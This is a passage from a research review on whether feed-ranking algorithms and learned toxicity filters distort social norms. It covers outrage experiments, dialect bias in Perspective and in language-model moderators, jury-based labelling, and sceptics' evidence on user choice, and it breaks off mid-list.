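Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from an invented network. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage and had more likes than the rest. The other group saw only neutral tweets. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, the odds of starting with an outraged tweet were about five to one in the outrage group, while the neutral group favoured a neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Outraged tweets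 earned more likes on average during the task, and both groups chose them more often as it went on.

In the second experiment, the researchers rewarded whichever style matched the group's network, and people who earned likes for neutral tweets learned to post them. This partly supports the critics' case, because it suggests that people's behaviour depends on what gets rewarded and that a platform can influence it. But it also means that social learning has no built-in tendency towards outrage.

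The experiments probably exaggerate conformity, since the researchers told participants to work out what their network liked. Brady and colleagues argue that ranking determines how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it can get, but their studies tested only the effect of the likes and did not vary a ranking algorithm.

### What people say they want to see

*Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news media and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. Such figures cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of users' choices, because people who enjoy political fights may follow accounts that supply them.

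In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what engages users from what they want to see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, rated the emotions and politics in each, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

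Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. This suggests engagement ranking serves people reasonably well on most subjects and worst on politics, where false impressions of other people may matter most.

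The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Such a feed could therefore mislead people in a different way, by hiding how many disagree with them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack the other side, those attacks became much less common, and the feed contained no more tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform choosing from thousands might get different results.

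What people want to see also differs from what they think. Someone may want to read opinions he rejects, or be tired of hearing ones he shares. The survey by Epstein and colleagues comes closer to the critics' claim because it compares feeds with users' values. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those that X's algorithm amplified.

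Those feeds date from September and October 2024. 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the platform has since cut recommendations of rage-provoking posts to about a tenth of their earlier level. If so, the current feed may be considerably less distorted than the one Epstein and colleagues measured.

### How ranking changes what people post

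Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on readers' beliefs misses how engagement ranking changes what people post. Clementson describes this ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. The supply could also change without anyone learning, if people whose calm posts get no response stop posting.

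Suppose that after some years of this, posts condemning the walk to school have risen from 10 to 20 per cent of the total. With r still at 6, they fill 60 per cent of a ranked feed. A researcher gives half the users a chronological feed, where these posts make up 20 per cent, and records a difference of 40 points. Without ranking, they would have stayed at 10 per cent of the total. The experiment does not measure the increase from 10 to 20 because both groups see posts from the same authors, who have all adapted to the ranking.

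The effect on beliefs could be even harder to detect. If seeing condemnation in a fifth of posts is enough to convince most people that it is common, both groups will give the same survey answer, and the experiment will find no effect even though ranking has changed what everyone believes. Clementson uses the supply argument to explain how mixed results on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious long-term risks. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own comparison. The algorithm still influences the chronological feed, since authors may already have learned to write for it and users may follow accounts that it first showed them.

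Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* also recommends studying social media in terms of supply and demand. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Jagadeesan, Immorlica and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which creators compete for recommendations through the content they design and can game the measure of engagement. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) adds that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. The 2021 outrage studies fit this account, though an increase of 2 to 3 per cent doesn't show how much the overall supply of content has changed.

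Because the supply argument explains why experiments find no effect, it needs a different test that could show it to be wrong. Researchers could randomly vary how many people see an author's posts, or change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other. X may provide a rougher test. If it stops counting replies when it ranks posts written to attract them, as its December code suggests, authors should write fewer of these posts, and the decline should also appear in chronological feeds. If authors keep writing as many as before, the supply argument will look much weaker.

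### Rapid change or stasis

If the entrenchment argument is right, feeds will lag behind changes in opinion, while if the distortion argument is right, a provocative minority can fill a feed long before most people agree with it. The table compares the squared rule, under which exposure depends on past clicks, with the formula at the start of this section, assuming that a view's share of past clicks equals its share of current posts.

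| Share of clicks and posts | Share of feed under the squared rule | Share of feed if its posts draw six times the reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 60% |

These predictions contradict each other for any one opinion, but a single system can produce both outcomes. Suppose the squared rule sets exposure, and condemning posts get six times as many clicks per view as calm ones. Condemnation then takes over if it starts with more than a seventh of past clicks and dies out if it starts with less. Starting from 15 per cent, it passes half of all clicks in the fifth round and reaches 87 per cent in the sixth. From 10 per cent, it falls below 1 per cent in three rounds. An opinion that gets no more clicks per view than its rival needs more than half of past clicks to take over.

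Ranking could therefore preserve norms that people rarely argue about while speeding up change in norms that make them angry. Few people post angry replies about how to queue, so clicks on that subject would mostly follow habit. Child safety provokes far more argument, and a new standard could spread through feeds before most parents had accepted it.

The kind of engagement a platform rewards may matter too. Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted content in line with their values. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts, but −0.07 for replies. Among Republicans, it was 0.22, 0.28 and 0.06. A feed trained mainly on likes might therefore show people more content that fits their existing values, while one trained mainly on replies might show them more content they object to. The figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, so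 they are suggestive at best.

X's feed amplified posts expressing tradition and obedience to rules, and demoted posts expressing care for others. The amplified values were on average at odds with users' own, even though favoring tradition looks like entrenchment. A post that defends tradition can also attack someone who broke with it, and amplifying such a post would spread both traditional values and anger.

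### Whether people have always attended to conflict

Newspapers put crime and scandal on their front pages, and villagers gossiped about neighbours who misbehaved, long before software ranked posts. Sceptics can fairly ask why software should get the blame for such an old habit. Brady and colleagues agree that the habit is old, and their theory depends on it, but they think the environment in which people use it has changed.

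In a village, people could hear only about quarrels involving someone they knew or knew of, so frequent condemnation was reasonable evidence that many neighbours disapproved. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that moral responses suited to such small groups often work poorly online. A feed can show a new quarrel every evening from among millions of strangers, so a parent who sees many quarrels there learns little about what other parents at her school disapprove of.

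The 2021 outrage paper adds that a platform influences the feedback people get for their own behaviour. By contrast, a reader who sent an angry letter to a newspaper did not find out within minutes how many strangers approved of it, or see the next day's front page change in response.

The comparison by Milli and colleagues also answers part of the objection. Each participant rated both sets of tweets, so their appetite for conflict was the same for each, yet the algorithm's selection was still angrier than the newest posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. Ranking therefore added anger beyond what came from users' choice of accounts. But the study compared ranked feeds only with chronological ones, so it does not show whether ranked feeds mislead people more than tabloids or village gossips did.

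## The case that learned filters impose one group's standards

A platform that wants a less hostile feed must decide which posts are hostile. Staff cannot read everything, so companies leave much of the sorting to toxicity classifiers, which learn from people's judgements of sample posts. Critics object that these judgements come from particular people, whose sense of what is rude or constructive then applies to everyone. These labels define what is acceptable more directly than past clicks do, because each label records a person's judgement of what is acceptable.

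### From a written rule to a lower rank

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

Making a classifier starts with guidelines for annotators, the people who label examples. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions to annotators required only one of those two conditions. A rude joke that keeps everyone talking is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

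The company then chooses annotators and merges their answers. Suppose a father posts that his nine-year-old "got his ass home from school all by himself". In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, "his ass" can simply mean "him", and the father is boasting about his son. Ten annotators read the sentence without knowing who wrote it. Seven call it offensive. The other three, the only ones from the community that talks this way, do not. The company takes a majority vote, so the sentence enters the training data labeled "offensive", with no record that three annotators disagreed or that only they knew the idiom.

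Hiring more annotators would not help. If three in ten available annotators come from the community and everyone votes as in the example, a random panel of five will call the sentence offensive 84 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 98 per cent of the time. Larger panels reduce accidental errors, but they also make the majority's verdict more likely to prevail.

In training, the model learns which wordings tend to carry the label. Perspective scores a short text without the speaker, the person addressed or the rest of the conversation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which "I saw his ass yesterday" received a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent.

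Someone must then set a threshold above which a post counts as toxic. Researchers have often used 0.7, but a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of people would object. Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a comment scoring 0.7 in that dataset had a 70 per cent chance of being toxic. In a forum where only 5 per cent of comments are toxic, a comment with the same score would have about an 11 per cent chance (odds of 70 to 30 multiplied by 5 to 95).

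A ranking system can also use the toxicity score without a threshold, by subtracting a penalty from each post's predicted engagement. Suppose the father's post has a predicted engagement of 0.18 in either wording, and the penalty is a tenth of the toxicity score. With the two scores above as stand-ins, the post ends up with 0.174 if it says "him" and 0.085 if it says "his ass". The platform has deleted nothing, so the father may never learn why few people saw his post. Fewer people can like it, so the logs contain less evidence that anyone enjoys posts in his dialect.

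Platforms can rank by other qualities in the same way. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) turned a political-science measure of eight anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, into prompts for the language model GPT-4. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, and participants' hostility to the other party fell modestly when high-scoring posts were moved down the feed.

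### What audits of older classifiers found

Two studies in 2019 found that classifiers penalised African American English. In one of them, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English.

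Sap and colleagues measured the errors in more detail, using software that inferred a tweet's dialect from its words. A model trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets wrongly classified 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. A model trained on another dataset wrongly classified 26.0 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent in white-aligned English. Tweets counted as inoffensive if the annotators had not flagged them, so the models were harsher on the dialect than the people whose labels they had learned from.

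The labels also depended on the instructions annotators received. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, annotators rated whether each tweet could offend anyone, from 0 for no to 1 for yes. The average for tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when annotators were told the likely dialect and asked to consider it. Better instructions can therefore remove part of the bias before training begins.

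Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57) and the more toxic they tended to find African American English. Race made less difference to ratings of the anti-Black posts. On average, Black participants rated them 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants 3.59. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs better than those of other participants. A filter may therefore adopt the standards of a group defined by shared beliefs, which demographic forms don't record.

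### Language models as judges

Platforms are now moving from classifiers like Perspective to language models, which can take a policy as input along with the post. A company can then rewrite the policy without collecting new labels. Overall accuracy is also high. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short hateful and harmless examples. All four scored above 95 per cent on balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless examples equal weight.

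Average results hid a long-standing gap in how well models detect hate speech against women. Wang and Song tested models on 421 sentences, changing only the group each sentence named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 sentences where Hy4 made this mistake, it described the version about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described the same sentence as an attack on a group when it named another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

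Naming a group no longer seems to cause many false alarms in these models. Differences in false alarms between groups across the full test mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The differences came from reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted community now uses for itself, which the test includes for only some groups. Older tools do worse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, most of which simply contained the word "gay".

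Learned filters still have difficulty judging reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight language-model systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and compared their judgments with those of annotators from the communities concerned. The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly all scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its makers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots.

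Several of these models, including GPT-4o, are well behind the best available in late 2026. The annotators also judged each post as if its author belonged to the community, but filters often lack that information. Written definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved only because an added rule made it more lenient towards both uses, which raised the risk of missing real abuse.

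Knowing who wrote a post helped human annotators, but giving a model this information can bias its judgements. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that names associated with different ethnic groups changed models' judgements of a writer's character and competence. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that how readily a model called a comment hateful often depended on which group the comment was about, and that more capable models generally had a higher threshold for calling comments about Black people hateful.

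Performance also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resembled hate, such as replies quoting an insult to condemn it. The table covers three of the systems, all language models. Each model's figures show how often it scored a hateful statement above a harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives native speakers' balanced accuracy on the same examples.

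| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better in English and Spanish but barely improved in Arabic or Hindi, so the gap between languages widened. All three, like WildGuard, are designed to screen requests to chatbots, and the test used them for a different task. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells moderation systems. In French the models matched the native speakers only because those speakers had called 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless examples hateful. This disagreement shows that even a carefully written test contains someone's contested judgement of what is acceptable.

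### When meanings change

A label records how certain people understood a phrase when they read it. If the father's idiom spread until only four people in ten minded it, a model trained on the old labels would still penalize it. It would also miss once-harmless words that had since become coded insults.

Retraining can correct both errors, but outsiders need to know when it happens. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. The labels changed because Jigsaw had retrained the model, but it had not published a log of its changes. Anyone tracking toxicity over those years could have mistaken the effect of retraining for a decline in toxic speech.

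Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close on 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests after February and explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Perspective's standards will outlast the service. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove text from their language models' training data, and researchers have used it to evaluate such models. If the filter removes too much African American English, a model may understand the dialect poorly, and a test that uses Perspective will not reveal the problem. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so later researchers can study what it penalised. To find out why, they would need the models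 and annotation guidelines, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release.

### The dispute over civility

Carstens and Frieß (2024) argue in *AI Within Online Discussions* that even a filter free of these errors, applying one standard of civility equally to everyone, could exclude people who already have less voice, because the standard favours the way educated and powerful people speak. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who associated the ideal of dispassionate argument with white middle-class men, and on Lynn Sanders, who pointed out that some citizens have had far more practice at formal argument than others.

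Tools that identify constructive comments can exclude people in a similar way. Many search for claims backed by reasons and discard stories, questions and simple agreement. A mother who describes how her son got lost on the way to school gives a reason to be careful, but the software may not recognize her story as an argument.

Rude speech can also serve a purpose. Carstens and Frieß cite William Labov's research on young Black speakers in American cities, for whom ritual insults built friendships and showed verbal skill. They add that disruptive speech can draw attention to the problems of people with little power. They also warn that people may censor themselves to get past filters, but they offer no measurements to support this prediction.

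Unfiltered abuse also silences people, often the same people whom filters silence. Hartmann and colleagues list the suppression of marginalised voices among its effects. Carstens and Frieß acknowledge research showing that incivility lowers people's hopes for public debate, and that frequent exposure to incivility makes it seem normal and worsens stereotypes of minorities.

Weak moderation can have far worse consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that concluded the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's algorithms amplified posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its systems failed to deal with those posts properly.

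Making a filter stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of silencing only by increasing the other. Sabadin and colleagues found that, for English text, a longer list of forbidden words reduced the share of hateful statements missed from 60.7 to 45.7 per cent but raised the share of harmless ones flagged from 52.7 to 70.2 per cent.

A better standard might reduce both errors. The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi, whom Carstens and Frieß also cite, would not count rudeness alone as incivility and would focus on behaviour that threatens democracy, especially attacks on social groups. That standard would allow the father's post but not a polite call to keep immigrants' children out of the school. It answers much of the objection about manners, but it requires a model that can recognise an attack without relying on rude words. Judging by the table, such models are becoming feasible in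 English and Spanish but remain far off in Arabic.

### Choosing a jury

Some researchers would keep the annotators' disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method in which a model predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what each customer will enjoy. Whoever runs the filter specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example by race, gender and politics. The software picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times with different jurors and takes the median result.

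If a simple majority decided, a jury with the same make-up as the ten annotators would still condemn the father's post, but a jury with seven of its twelve seats reserved for his community would clear it.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities on sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries. The original annotators were 74 per cent white, and the 16 juries the researchers analysed had 2.9 times the original share of non-white members. These juries changed about 14 per cent of the verdicts, more often on comments the annotators had disagreed about. Giving minorities more seats does not necessarily make a filter more permissive, and six of the moderators expected their juries to label more comments toxic.

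Somebody still has to choose the jury, and the method does not specify who should choose it or on what grounds. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and they want companies to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. Inviting the public to help write the standards would spread that power, but someone would still have to decide whom to invite.

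Selecting jurors by race or gender may also overlook the differences that matter most. In the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues, beliefs about racism divided annotators more sharply than race did. The method also cannot represent people who were never recruited as annotators. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the requested jurors because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits.

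The jury also returns a single verdict. Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores that show how far people agree, which would distinguish a sentence that seven of ten annotators found offensive from one that all ten did. The father's neighbours and a stranger who dislikes swearing might still disagree about his post, and the platform would have to decide whose view determines where it ranks in each of their feeds.

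## The case that feeds mostly reflect what people choose

Sceptics argue that people choose which accounts to follow, which videos to finish and when to close the app, and that ranking software mostly learns from those choices. A stranger who dislikes swearing, for example, may never have wanted to see the father's post, however a filter classified it. Feeds may contain plenty of nasty material, but on this view changing a platform's ranking would do little to change what its users believe or tolerate.

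### Who sees extreme material

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues made the best-known statement of this case in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, June 2024). They argue that research does not support three common beliefs about false and extremist posts: that most people see a lot of them, that algorithms are the main reason they do, and that these posts cause wider problems such as polarization.

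Many alarming figures are given without a total to compare them with. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but they made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in Facebook's news feed. Around that election, 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites went to 490 untrustworthy websites, and a small minority of people made most of those visits. On Twitter, 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious sites. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3 per cent of users accounted for 79.8 per cent of exposure to extremist channels.

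Those viewers often found the material themselves. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, 41 per cent of views of far-right YouTube videos came from a link on another website, and 36 per cent came directly after another YouTube video. In another study, only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and total consumption of fringe content did not measurably change.

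This evidence bears on norms only indirectly. A post calling parents negligent is neither false nor extremist, so none of these counts would include it. Some of the review's figures also support the critics' case. Among links publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0 per cent of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5 per cent in representative data. Budak and colleagues use this to show that share counts exaggerate how much fake news people read. But a feed consists of what people post and share, so a user who treats it as a sample of what others read will make the same mistake.

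Most of the exposure figures date from 2016 to 2021, before Twitter became X, and come from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more exposure elsewhere, where platforms spend less on moderation. They also relied heavily on an experiment in which chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Later experiments on X have had more mixed results. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while reducing hostility has had a measurable effect. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes a study in which recommendations led people to follow new accounts. If so, sceptics cannot treat the accounts someone follows purely as evidence of what that person already wanted.

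### What happened when researchers slanted the menu

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions when people remain free to choose. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, using YouTube's own recommendations as a starting point. In three of their four experiments, participants saw a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Balanced menus offered two videos from each side, while slanted menus offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that opposed it. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with either. The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, and sessions averaged 23 minutes.

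The slanted menus changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who had balanced menus, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted menus made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence, and whether the videos became more extreme or stayed the same made no detectable difference.

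The 23-minute exposure was long compared with similar experiments, though critics can object that it was still too short. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of those experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and some of the experiments changed attitudes. Liu and colleagues' own setup could also detect persuasion, since the first video slightly shifted moderates' opinions in some conditions.

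The viewing figures give less support to the view that feeds mostly reflect what people choose. Someone who picked at random from slanted menus would have a 75 per cent chance of staying on the starting side at the first choice. That chance would fall to 63, 56 and 53 per cent over the next three choices, because each pick from the other side tilts the next menu that way. The average is 62 per cent, 12 points higher than with balanced menus. Conservatives' viewing shifted by the full 12 points and liberals' by half that, while participants' preference for their own side added only 4 to 5 points to what chance would produce. In this setting, the menus influenced viewing at least as much as taste did. On the real YouTube, though, people can also switch to videos about something other than the minimum wage.

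Sceptics might add that ranking can serve tastes people have no other way to express. Milli and colleagues point out that users can follow an account but cannot follow only its most emotional posts, so they might prefer a ranked feed even if it is angrier than a chronological one. In their survey, however, participants wanted political tweets less when the algorithm had chosen them.

The YouTube experiments measured opinions on policy, trust in the media and feelings towards the other party, but not beliefs about what other people think. The mother in the example started driving because she had changed her mind about what other parents thought. Her own view on whether a nine-year-old can walk to school may never have changed, and experiments like these would have recorded no effect on her.

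### Distorted compared with what?

Any rule for choosing posts favours some over others, so a critic who calls a feed distorted has to say what an undistorted one would be. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) makes this point about proposed laws against “amplification”, a word that means little until someone specifies what the feed is being compared with.

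The usual alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used that group as their comparison in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* and found that ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Stray and colleagues note that, even with such a good control group, the difference appeared only when the researchers compared whole parties. An individual politician's amplification was not associated with party membership.

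Chronological feeds are also biased, because they give the most space to whoever posts most. Suppose a mother follows ten parents. Nine of them each post once a day about letting their children walk, and the tenth posts nine times a day to condemn them. That one parent supplies half of her chronological feed. Suppose also that condemnation takes up 40 per cent of a ranked feed, and that a survey finds 20 per cent of all parents at her child's school disapprove, including some who never post.

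| Baseline | Condemnation in the baseline | What a ranked feed with 40% appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 50% | Cuts condemnation by a fifth |
| One post from each parent | 10% | Quadruples it |
| Survey of all parents at the school | 20% | Doubles it |

X partly corrects the bias towards frequent posters by discounting repeated posts from one author. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the control group had a chronological feed and one alternative feed deliberately ranked "super-posters" lower.

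The choice of baseline can also hide effects that critics worry about. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated 100 users with identical interests. The system showed each user the most relevant posts but boosted a few favoured accounts, and users had a 5 per cent chance of following any account they saw. After 50 rounds, the favoured accounts got no more exposure in the ranked feed than in a chronological one, so the standard measure showed no amplification. The boost had already led users to follow the favoured accounts, which raised those accounts' exposure in the chronological feed too. When the earlier ranking had been fair, the same measure showed a large boost giving favoured accounts about four times as many views.

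Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the simulation exaggerates how much past ranking determines whom they follow. The simulation is still relevant to audits of live feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that right-leaning accounts appeared in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed more often than expected from the accounts participants followed. If earlier recommendations had already led people to follow such accounts, that comparison would understate the total effect of recommendations.

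The survey is the best of these baselines for studying norms. Researchers can compare what people believe about others with what those others report about themselves, without deciding what a neutral feed would contain. They still have to choose whose views count, since parents at a school may differ from the rest of the town, and both may differ from the users of X.

### What editors left out

Sceptics also question whether feeds are worse than what preceded them. Editors and broadcasters once decided which opinions deserved debate. Dan Williams argues in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (Public Seminar, 2025) that they excluded views that were common among the public but rare among people like themselves. Williams cites research finding that, on cultural issues such as immigration and crime, the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as conservative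 members are from socialist ones. Social media gave people with these excluded views an audience, and they learned how many others agreed. On this account, feeds changed norms mainly by revealing opinions that already existed.

The same openness helped groups that established media had neglected. Nieman Lab's *Algorithms, lies, and social media* describes a time when people saw the internet as a force for good that had propelled Black Lives Matter and the Arab Spring.

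A wider range of opinion is a gain for deliberation, but it does not make a feed an accurate guide to how common each opinion is. The newly visible views should be about as popular in surveys as they look online if Williams is right, and less popular if engagement ranking distorts norms. Williams accepts that algorithms make popular content worse than it would otherwise be, and denies only that they deserve most of the blame.

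The argument also seems to conflict with the *Nature* review, which attributes most extremist viewing to a narrow fringe. Both can be right about different material, since many people want less immigration but few support white supremacy. But popularity cannot explain why a fringe opinion fills the feeds of people who do not share it.

Newspapers also made it easier to judge a norm, because readers of the same paper knew that their neighbours had seen the same front page. The mother cannot tell whether any other parent at the school saw the posts that worried her.

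### Causes outside the feed

If a child in the mother's town disappeared on the way to school and television covered the case for a week, many parents would start driving their children, whatever X showed them. Political norms also change for reasons outside the feed. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams attributes much of America's polarization to a realignment of the parties that began when the Democrats embraced civil rights. Partisan radio and cable news added to it after 1987, when the Reagan administration ended a rule requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects fairly.

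Two studies led by Levi Boxell support this account. One found that between 1996 and 2016, polarization rose most among older Americans, who used social media least. The other followed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States and fell in half of the countries, including in years when social media was spreading.

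These comparisons make it hard to argue that feeds are the main cause of polarization, but feeds could still have a smaller effect that other forces outweighed in the countries where hostility fell. Feeds could also affect older Americans indirectly, if television presenters take their stories and tone from social media. Budak and colleagues similarly suggest that social media could push news producers towards sensational or partisan content. They also stress influence in the other direction, since false claims often start with politicians and reach most people through television.

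### Small effects and slow ones

An effect too small to notice in one person can still matter in a population. In the gun-control experiment by Liu and colleagues, the plausible range for conservatives extended up to a shift of 0.04, which is equivalent to 16 per cent of them moving one step on every five-point question. A shift of that size could decide a close vote, though it would make no difference to a school rule that four in five parents support. Averages also don't show who moved, since a shift of 0.01 might mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in a hundred crossed the whole scale. Budak and colleagues want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest users for a similar reason.

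Slow change is harder to assess. Suppose a feed moves opinion by 0.002 a month, far too little for the YouTube experiments to detect. If none of that change fades, it adds up to 0.12 after five years, more than twice the largest effect of the slanted menus. If 30 per cent of the total fades each month, it never exceeds 0.007. Budak and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes usually fade quickly, which favours the lower figure. However, when a recommendation leads someone to follow an account, that account keeps posting, so its influence may last longer than a single video's.

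Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in the network as a whole. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they simulated a switch to chronological feeds for everyone, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more in every month. The model does not cover users' beliefs. It also reproduces real behaviour imperfectly, since its simulated users spread their attention only about half as widely as real users did.

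Sceptics and critics therefore disagree about several matters of fact:

- **Beliefs about others.** Critics expect people to mistake a ranked feed for a fair sample of opinion. Sceptics expect them to allow for its slant, or to rely on what they know from elsewhere.
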